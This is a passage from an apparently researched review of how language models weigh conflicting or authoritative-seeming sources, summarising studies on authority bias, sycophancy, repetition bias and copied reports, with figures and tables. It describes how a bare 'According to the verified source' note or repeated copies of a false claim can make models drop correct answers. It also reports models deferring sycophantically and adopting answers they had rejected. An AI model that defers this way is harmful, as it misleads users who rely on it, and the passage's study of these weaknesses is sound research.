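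Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal writing because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they began some texts with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. They then added unlabelled texts that agreed with one group more often than the other. When both groups had equal support, the model preferred neither. When nine texts agreed with one group for every one that agreed with the other, the model favoured the better-supported group, even on new people for whom there was no supporting text. This resembles the implicit meta-learning that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with random tags.

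The preference for newspapers over novels could be changed in the same way. Equal support for both styles removed it, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. So formal style seems to help a claim because formal texts have agreed with the majority in the past. An encyclopedia that disagrees with the majority would then still benefit from its formal style, whether it is right or has printed an error like *dord*.

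### Grouping authors by persona

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a broader explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Their *persona hypothesis* is that a model groups authors who write alike and tend to believe the same things into personas. If one group is usually right, the model can infer from a passage's style or content that its author belongs to that group, and continue the passage truthfully. A health agency and a good newspaper would share a persona even if they never wrote about the same topics.

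Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Alpaca, a chat model, as it read questions that invite common misconceptions. The classifier could predict whether the coming answer would be truthful, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The activity therefore carried some information about the answer's truthfulness before the model began writing, although the classifier did no better than chance on one of the six largest topics.

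The researchers also trained Alpaca to answer some of these questions truthfully and tested it on others with no facts in common. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia gave no improvement. We would expect this if training had switched the model to a different persona. But the right reply to many of the questions is "no", so the model may instead have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

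Joshi and colleagues also generated equations from several artificial authors. For each operator, an author used either the true or the false meaning. When some authors were reliable across all operators, a small model trained on the equations correctly expected another reliable author to be right about an operator that author had never used. When each author was right about a different set of operators, the model could not do this. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but labelling every equation with its author made the task easy. Real authors are also less consistent across subjects. A good medical journal, for example, may be unreliable about painters.

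A later study suggests that models don't need differences in style to tell true text from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of statements, either both true or both false, written in the same style. The models memorised the facts first. Much later they developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones, and used it to predict the second statement. In Llama 3 8B, placing two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4.55. A model can apparently assess a claim by comparing the statements around it with facts it has already learned.

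For this to help in ordinary pretraining, false statements have to cluster in the same documents. Ravfogel and colleagues found such clustering in news articles, at about twice the rate expected by chance. However, the labels they used mark events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than errors in the article, so the result is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, "true" meant the answer that occurred most often in training. This is a problem for any source that corrects a common error. If a model already associates the painter with 5 May, the encyclopedia's different date looks like a mistake and counts against the entry, though the rest of the entry may be accurate enough to outweigh it.

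### When a minority claim survives

Formal style is probably too weak to make a model prefer the encyclopedia's date over one that nineteen other pages agree on. When newspapers and novels made conflicting claims equally often, the newspapers' version won 64% of the time, while in Krestnikov's experiments a majority of just 60 to 40 won 72%. The models and texts differed too much for an exact comparison, but style can probably decide a near tie and not much more. If the encyclopedia's date were repeated six times, it might beat six or seven informal pages.

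Where the nineteen pages got their date matters more. If their mistakes were separate, they would probably give several different dates, and the encyclopedia's date could be the most common even with a small share of the total. If they all copied one page, they give the same wrong date, which is then easily the most common. Frequency matching therefore puts a correct minority at the greatest disadvantage when the majority is least independent, which is the opposite of what follows from Bayes' rule.

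A model may give a claim more probability if the claim follows a consistent rule. Imagine an encyclopedia that dates all Russian events by the old Julian calendar. Its dates would conflict with most of the web, but a model could learn to convert between the calendars and predict them. Krestnikov's results suggest that such dates should get the probability expected from their frequency, while unpredictable errors would get less. The Julian dates still wouldn't be the most likely answer. The details of Lillian Mountweazel's life lack even this advantage, because nobody could infer her photographs of rural mailboxes from her fountain designs.

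A claim that no other text contradicts has a better chance, provided the question points to it, as a request to define *esquivalience* does.

The wording of a question can also make a model more likely to repeat a claim that other texts contradict. A model trained on the publications of early 1939 would probably still answer that coelacanths were extinct, despite the formality of Smith's letter. But if somebody asked what *Nature* had reported that March, the question would point to the letter rather than the textbooks, and the model might answer correctly.

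## When one trusted document contradicts what the model remembers

If a search put Smith's letter in the context of the early 1939 model, the model would have two answers about coelacanths, the one it had stored and the one in the letter. To test which answer a model will give, researchers usually ask a question that it answers correctly on its own, ask it again with a document or note that gives a different answer, and count how often the model changes its answer.

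The early results seemed to conflict. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the names in reference passages with other names, and found that question-answering models often gave the name they had memorised anyway. In 2024 Xie and colleagues reported that newer chat models readily accepted a document that contradicted them, as long as it was coherent. ClashEval, a test from the same year, helped explain the difference by showing that models were more likely to switch when they were unsure of their own answer, and less likely when the document's answer was far from it.

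### What a "verified source" can overturn

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested a document only one sentence long. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether Ophelia is a moon of Uranus or of Saturn, and then added a note before the question: "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn." The note did not name the source or give any evidence. In seven of the eight models, it overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it.

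| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Correct answers overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 0.6% |

Some of the overturned answers were probably lucky guesses. With two options, a model that knew nothing would be wrong half the time. OLMo-3.1 was wrong about that often, so its 82.9% is weak evidence about what happens to real knowledge. But the note also overturned most of Grok-4.20's correct answers, and guesses can account for only about a tenth of those, since Grok-4.20 was wrong only 9% of the time.

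Kumar and Chopra treat Gemini-3.1-Pro as a real exception, because the same prompts changed the answers of all seven other models. They had no access to its internals, so they can't say why it resisted. Their software also extracted a clear answer from only 77% of the model's replies.

Misleading context can override even facts that a model appears to know perfectly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The model was more likely to keep its correct answer if it could also answer related questions. In a milder test, in which other AI agents gave or hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts whose related facts the model knew best and by 28.8% for those whose related facts it knew worst. A lone claim usually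 comes with few related facts, so a contradicting document may easily override it even if the model has learned it.

The wording of the note mattered a great deal. Kumar and Chopra tried several versions on the five models whose weights are public. "One source suggests the answer might be X" had the least effect on all five, and "According to the verified source" had the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer 10% of the time with no note, about 13% with the hedged note, 21% with "It is strongly suggested", and 66% or 67% with notes that cited a verified source. A careful writer would report a lone claim in roughly the same way as the hedged note, so a document that does this may influence a model's answer much less than one that presents the same claim as verified.

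These figures may overstate the effect of a sentence in a real search result. When Kumar and Chopra put the endorsement inside a block marked as a retrieved document, Qwen3.5's wrong answers on one set of questions fell from 85% to 41%, and GPT-OSS's from 98% to 70%. That is still a large effect for a claim with no evidence behind it.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Chatbots also tend to agree with whatever their users assert, a behavior called *sycophancy* that developers train models to avoid. If deference to sources were the same behavior, this training should reduce it too. To test this, Kumar and Chopra replaced the note with a claim from the user: "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is Saturn." The source's note raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by one. For GPT-5.4, the note raised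 the rate by 35 points and the user's claim lowered it by three. The two had about the same effect on Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2.

The prompts differed in wording as well as speaker ("pretty sure" is weaker than "verified"), so the researchers also looked inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Kumar and Chopra averaged these lists over prompts with a misleading source note, then subtracted the average for prompts without one. The difference is a *direction*, which shows how the note typically shifts the numbers. They computed another direction for the user's claim. Then they gave the model misleading prompts again while erasing the part of its internal activity that lay along one direction. If both habits relied on the same mechanism, erasing either direction should weaken both.

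The table shows how far each operation changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction erased | After a source's note | After a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

Erasing the user direction had little effect on deference to sources, so a model that has learned not to flatter its users could still follow a bad document. But in OLMo-3.1, erasing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as erasing the user direction did.

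The two directions are also nearly parallel. Kumar and Chopra think that most of what they share may represent only that somebody has endorsed an answer, with a small remainder representing who it was. In another experiment, they kept the text the same and changed only the internal signal that distinguishes a source from a user. Shifting it towards "user" closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of deference.

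The method failed on two models. In OLMo-2, erasing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as erasing the source direction, so the researchers couldn't attribute the effect to the source direction specifically. In Gemma-4, a similar direction tracked whether a note was present but had almost no effect on whether the model followed the note. Erasing that direction lowered the rate of wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%.

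The operation looks promising as a remedy in Qwen3.5, where it cut wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%, but less so in GPT-OSS, where they fell from 59.9% to 44.0%. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, so a model that ignored every source would also have passed.

### How much weight the model's own answer keeps

Kawada and Kellis measured how much a model's initial leaning still counts once evidence arrives. They recorded the probability that a model gave to various answers before it had seen any evidence, showed it a proposed answer, and recorded the probabilities again. They describe the change like this:

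final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the evidence

Bayes' rule requires w, the weight on the reader's prior belief, to be 1, because new evidence adds to that belief. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. In every model, it was lower when the proposed answer seemed to come from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it seemed to come from a user (0.30 to 0.85).

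In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 50 to 1, and the calculator is reliable enough that its report should multiply the odds on 137 by 20. If these are the only two possible answers, a rational reader would still favour 127, by 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5 to 1. With w at 0.4, the initial 50 is replaced by 50^0.4, or about 4.8, so the model favours 137 by 20 ÷ 4.8, or about 4.2 to 1.

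| Weight on the initial answer | Final probability of 137 |
|---|---|
| 1 (rational reader) | 29% |
| 0.65 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 90% |

Throughout the measured range, this model would switch to the wrong answer on evidence that should have left it favouring the right one.

The push was much bigger in the real models, where it multiplied the odds on the proposed answer by at least about 1,100. A push that large could be reasonable if the source is an excellent calculator, whose rare mistakes might be any number. But an excellent calculator doesn't justify a low w, because the push already includes the reader's trust in the source.

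Underweighting the initial answer does help when that answer is wrong. If the model favoured 137 by 50 to 1 and the calculator correctly reported 127, a rational reader would give 127 a probability of only 29%, while a model with w = 0.4 would give it 81%.

The model's initial leaning still has some influence, so it more readily accepts errors it was already inclined to make. For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis identified the wrong answer that a model most often gave unprompted, then proposed it to the same model. Gemma-4-31B accepted this answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Two Llama models with 70 billion weights accepted their most frequent wrong answers 99% of the time, compared with roughly 65% for the other wrong answers.

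It is reasonable to accept a plausible answer more readily than an implausible one. But a model may well share its sources' mistakes, since it learned from similar text. It will therefore probably accept a popular misconception from an encyclopedia more readily than a surprising fact, such as the discovery of a living coelacanth.

Models also gave more weight to a claim that sounded like the output of an instrument. Users persuaded all nine models more often when they wrote "my calculator showed" a number than when they wrote "I believe the answer is" the same number, and the difference was typically about 18 percentage points. As with the "verified source", the label is the model's only evidence of where the claim came from.

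### Checks that do not change the answer

Perhaps a model would reject a document's claim if it could tell the claim was wrong. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must set several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the list.

Twelve models were tested on proposed puzzle solutions that each broke at least one condition. When the models only had to judge whether a solution was valid, and had room to reason before answering, eleven of them rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. In separate trials, the models had to solve the puzzle themselves after a tool or a user had proposed the same invalid solution, and all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time. Having rejected a solution earlier made almost no difference to whether a model adopted it. Qwen3-32B,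 for example, rejected every invalid solution when asked to check it but used every one when asked to solve the puzzle.

Some models may have had no better answer of their own. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. But Kawada and Kellis found the same gap in physics and molecular biology problems. Where the models could check reasonably well, they still adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, depending on the model and the task. The check had a measurable effect on only one of these tasks, comparing two strands of DNA, which was also the easiest to check.

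On the science problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted 45% of wrong answers in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most. This suggests that longer reasoning can help a model check the answer, although the experiment did not assign reasoning length at random.

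A model's internal activity can even contain evidence of an error that has little effect on its answer. In sums like the calculator example, a wrong last digit is an easily checked sign of a wrong answer. A simple classifier could tell from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity whether the proposed answer had the right last digit, at least as well as it could from Gemma-4-E4B's. Artificially strengthening or weakening this signal moved Gemma's rate of accepting proposed answers from 37% to 53% but barely changed Llama's.

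Most lone claims can't be checked as decisively as these, because a fact like a photographer's date of birth can't be calculated. There are weaker signs of error, such as the missing etymology in the entry for *dord*. A model might well point out that omission if asked to assess the entry, but still define the word as "density" if asked what it means.

### False claims in hospital notes and on Reddit

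Omar and colleagues tested language models on medical text in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used real hospital discharge summaries, each with one invented recommendation added, as well as common health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios.

According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, but almost 47% when it was in a discharge summary. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that there were 20 models and that mistakes in social media conversations fooled them less often. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that appeals to authority also made the models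 more likely to accept a false claim, and that larger models tended to do better.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The study's comparison doesn't quite show this, because the claims differed as well as the format. A model has probably read many refutations of a popular myth, but an invented instruction in one patient's notes is new and may not contradict anything specific that the model has stored. Bian and colleagues' older experiment is better evidence that format itself matters, because it kept the false statements the same across formats.

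The discharge summaries still closely match the case of a lone claim in a trusted source. One false statement appears among true ones in a usually reliable kind of document, and nothing else in the context contradicts it.

### What resistance would cost

Every prompt in the medical study contained false information, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Similarly, the "verified source" test counts only questions the model had already answered correctly, so deferring to the note could never improve a score.

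In ordinary use, systems search because the model may not know the answer or may be out of date. Even a wrong document can help if it is close to the truth. Kawada and Kellis found that on arithmetic problems a model almost never solved alone, showing it a wrong answer close to the correct one raised its rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems it usually solved, a similar hint lowered the rate from 76.3% to 22.4%.

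To tell whether a model defers too much, researchers have to measure how it responds to both correct and incorrect sources. Kawada and Kellis did this, and so did *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The latter study tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Each prompt contained an assertion from a user, one from a document, both or neither, and each assertion could be right or wrong.

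The models switched to the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average when their own answer was wrong and a single outside source was right. If they were right and the source was wrong, they kept their answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Most models relied more on documents than on users, and post-training strengthened this preference, but it nearly disappeared when the assertions were written to fit the question instead of following a bare template. A detailed, relevant passage may persuade a model whether it comes from a document or a user.

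Kawada and Kellis give a formula for when consulting a source is worthwhile. Let G be the model's accuracy without the source, P₊ its accuracy when the source is right, and P₋ its accuracy when the source is wrong. If P₊ is higher than P₋, the source helps when the share of the time it is right exceeds:

(G − P₋) ÷ (P₊ − P₋)

Li and colleagues' results provide rough numbers. Suppose a model accepts a document's correction 90% of the time and keeps its own right answer against a wrong document 31% of the time. Suppose also that the model never drops a right answer after reading a correct document, and never replaces a wrong answer with a right one after reading a wrong document. If the model is right 80% of the time alone, its accuracy with a correct document, P₊, is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and its accuracy with a wrong one, P₋, is 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.25. The document then improves accuracy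 on average if it is right more than about 75% of the time.

| Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy the document needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 95% | 94% |

A model that copied every document would break even when the document was exactly as accurate as the model itself, so these models are not far from copying. With an encyclopedia that is right 98% of the time, the model that scored 80% alone would score about 97%. It would lose accuracy only on the questions that the encyclopedia gets wrong, where its score drops from 80% to 25%.

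Training can make a model better at resisting wrong assertions, but the model then benefits less from right ones. Li and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on examples with every combination of right and wrong assertions. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 52% when the assertions were wrong and fell from 97% to 90% when they were right. If 98% of the assertions a model meets are right, the original model would score about 95% and the finetuned one about 89%. The finetuned model is more accurate overall only if more than about 15% of the assertions are wrong.

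The resistant version would therefore be better for reading internet forums, and the original for reading a major encyclopedia. A single model could do both if it deferred more to reliable sources. Li and colleagues labelled their assertions only as coming from a user or a document, and both were equally likely to be wrong, so their results can't show whether any of the 27 models would do this.

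## When one trusted source is outnumbered by weaker ones

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a source's name affects how much weight a model gives to a document. They showed models two documents that disagreed and changed only the names attached to them. They then repeated the document from the weaker source to see whether models still preferred the stronger source.

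### Invented people and invented registries

The researchers used invented sources because real ones would have complicated the experiment. A model may remember what a newspaper published or associate the paper with a political side. They also took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, for example by moving a date of birth by up to a year. This gave them 7,440 conflict pairs, each made up of two tables that differ in one detail. In one pair, both tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Because she is fictional, no model learned her date of birth in training.

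There were four kinds of source: government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers, named private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models, all open, had between 3 and 72 billion weights and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw both tables and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, rescaled so that the two added up to 100%, and calculated a score:

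source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

Suppose a model tends to choose the second table. With no sources named, it gives the 1986 date a probability of 30% when the table with that date comes first. If the first table then names the registry and the second names a social media user, the probability rises to 42%, for a score of +12 points. With the tables in the opposite order, it rises from 70% to 78%, for a score of +8. The average score is +10. Subtracting the probability without named sources removes the effect of the table's position and any tendency to find one date more plausible than the other.

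All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. Rewording the instructions or replacing the answer letters with numbers didn't change the combined ranking.

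Models also leaned towards more popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or fewer, and users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", so the models weren't just choosing the bigger number. But popularity can be a poor guide to accuracy, as with the gossip websites that ranked high on PageRank.

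Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably measure these preferences. Schuster and colleagues asked each of the 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was significantly stronger than the preference it showed in its behavior, and in 38 the reverse was true.

### How often the models declined to choose

When neither table names a source, there is no good reason to choose either date. Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", and measured its average probability.

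| Model | No sources named | Sources named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| The other seven | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.2% to 3.8% |

Seven of these models almost never flagged a conflict, even when a suitable answer was available. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since OLMo 2 32B is among the seven.

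Naming the sources should make models less likely to abstain, because knowing that a date comes from a registry is some reason to prefer it. The probability of abstaining fell by more than a few percentage points in only two models, and it rose by about ten points in two others. When the models chose a date, 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

### Two users, one table, and one user twice

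Schuster and colleagues then tested one government agency against social media in three ways. In the first, two users each had a separate table with the same date. In the second, a single table named both users as its sources. In the third, one user's table appeared twice. The last two columns below show how far the models' average preference moved from its level with one table on each side, and which side the models then preferred.

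| Social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Shift in preference | Preferred side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user's table, twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models treated the first and third cases alike. A reader who counted sources would instead treat the first two alike, because the same number of users support the date in both, and would find the third no more convincing than a single table. Naming a second user moved the models' preference by 6 points, repeating the text moved it by 30, and doing both moved it by 34, so nearly all of the effect came from the repeated text. This is *repetition bias*, a preference for whatever appears more often in the context, even when the repeats come from one source.

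Schuster and colleagues did not look for the cause inside the models. A likely explanation is that a detail that has appeared twice in a document is more likely to appear again than one that has appeared once, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting this. In the one-table case, each date appears in only one table, so relying on such counts would not lead a model to switch.

A careful reader could have stayed with the agency in all three cases. Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time and each user 60%, and only two dates are possible. The agency's report gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of its date. Each independent user who disagrees divides those odds by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40), so two users reduce them to 4 to 1, while one user posting twice reduces them only to 6 to 1. Two users could cancel out the agency only if each were right at least 75% of the time.

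The agency's name still had some effect, because repetition shifted answers even more when no table named a source. But the models usually chose the answer from a repeated table with no source over the answer from a single table with a named source. If a search returned an encyclopedia entry with the correct date and two forum posts, one copied from the other, with the wrong date, these models would probably give the wrong date.

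### Copies of a claim that nobody disputes

Nothing in the context contradicts a lone claim, but copying can still make it look better supported. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled news articles had near-copies from another outlet. They then gave four models reports from invented outlets about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they couldn't tell which claims were true.

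| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three in different words, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

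Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so adding copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. The two smaller models usually rejected a claim when shown a single report but accepted it when shown three reprints of that report, even when a note explained that the reprints were one source.

Llama 3.2 3B was also one of the 13 models Schuster and colleagues tested. In their study it followed a table that one user had posted twice, but here three copies from one outlet had no effect on it. Schuster and colleagues had the model choose between two claims, whereas here it judged whether a single claim was true. Repetition by one source may matter more when a model has to choose between claims.

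Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four that always reasons before answering, did better. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with identical copies, but the increase was not statistically significant. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, though, and anyone can reword a report. With the note, its acceptance fell to zero for true and false claims alike, even though three copies of one wire story are worth as much as one report. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

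Attributing three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not make any model more likely to accept them. Phi-4's acceptance rate fell from 90% to 55%, possibly because rival organisations would not normally publish identical text.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web passages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and gave four models passages that opposed their initial answers, without naming the sources. All four models changed their answers more often when given paraphrases of a single passage than when given different passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 75.6% of the time with paraphrases and 63.7% with different passages. When different passages did change an answer, however, fewer were needed, an average of 1.4 compared with 2.2 paraphrases.

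### Attempts to reduce repetition bias

Schuster and colleagues first tried instructing the model to work out which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility. A second version of the instruction added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". Both weakened the bias, the second slightly more, but only Llama 3.1 70B returned to its original ranking of sources.

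Finetuning worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the same probabilities as the teacher whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repeat)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher's input leaves out the repeat. If the teacher gives the registry's date 60%, the student is trained to give it 60% too, even when the other table appears twice. The first term keeps the student from losing the teacher's source preferences during training.

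The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. The results below reflect both the finetuning and the instruction to assess credibility.

| Government compared with | Preference without repetition | Shift caused by repetition |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 29.6 before, 21.5 after | 45.9 before, 9.6 after |
| Social media | 3.4 before, 9.1 after | 33.2 before, 7.2 after |

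The first row gives the study's main figures, a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias with 72.5% of the original preference retained. Repetition had reversed the ranking so easily because this model initially preferred government to social media by only 3.4 points, as the second row shows. If repetition still shifts the model's preference in the same direction after training, the model goes from favoring the repeated social media claim by about 30 points to favoring the government claim by about 2.

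All the agreeing tables in these tests were identical, so it isn't clear how the finetuned model would treat independent corroboration. If it has learned to ignore a second table with the same date, it might also ignore a second archive that had checked the date itself.

Another approach is to remove copies before the model reads them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each group of detected copies. The models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims, and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims on average. But the text-comparison software detected none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which checks whether a report adds new names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of these. It caught only 17% of real articles by journalists working from a shared source, because journalists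 usually add their own details.

### Preferences among real outlets

A model's preferences among real news organisations can depend on more than the type of source. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024. Each question came with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and the models had to cite what they used. Left-leaning outlets received 52.5% to 55.3% of the citations, depending on the model. Removing the outlets' names shrank this lead, and swapping the names between articles moved the preference with them. GPT-4o identified an outlet's political leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but an article's leaning from its text only 63.6% of the time.

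In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models equivalent news stories and research papers labelled with different source names. The larger models had stronger preferences and largely agreed about which sources were best. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health, but only 19% on computer vision. An encyclopedia's reputation may likewise count for more on some subjects than on others.

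Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, so a trusted source can lose its advantage if the label is unfamiliar. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year.

Instructions did little to help here too. Telling models not to favor any source barely changed their choices in Khan and colleagues' tests, and similar instructions usually increased the imbalance in Dai and colleagues' tests.

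These results show that a real source's name can affect which article a model cites when the content stays the same. Choosing an article to cite is different from deciding which of two dates is right, so the results don't directly show which outlet a model would believe.

### Reasoning and search

Schuster and colleagues had the models answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and they warn that other forms of testing could give different results. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tables were in English and did not differ in style.

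Forcing a model to choose can greatly increase how often it accepts false claims. When Metales and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% of false claims after a single report, compared with 64% when it had to choose, and was unsure about the rest. Copies of the report still raised acceptance to 59%, and three different wordings raised it to 100%.

The effect of reasoning is less clear. Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This average could hide changes in opposite directions, but there was no sign that reasoning generally corrected the models' answers.

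Source preferences also persist in newer models that reason while they search. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse item came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time.

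Song and colleagues also found that models learned to prefer a source when training examples more often paired it with the better item. This resembles the implicit meta-learning experiments, in which models gave more weight to a tag that had usually come with accurate definitions. Adding missing information to an item's description weakened the preference, so models seem to rely more on the source when they know less about the item. If the same is true of facts, the source's name should matter a great deal for lone claims.

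Current reasoning models can weigh dependent reports correctly when the prompt gives them the necessary numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, set puzzles in which two sources each made three reports about whether a hidden value was 0 or 1. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, and as one if they always repeat one another. They should count as 1.70 reports when the correlation is 0.3, and as 1.27 when it is 0.6.

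Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at low reasoning effort, matched these values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, gave too much weight to agreeing reports, counting three pure repeats as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, stayed too close to the starting probability and gave agreeing reports less weight than a single one deserved. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap, since these are different models.

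Telling the models to count each source once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were pure repeats, but made them worse when the errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so they ignored useful evidence in the independent case and their answers also got worse.

Shao and colleagues stated in their puzzle prompts which reports shared a source. Search results rarely include this information, so a model reading three web pages about a painter would first have to work out that two of them were copied from the third.

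## Whether models say that a claim rests on one source

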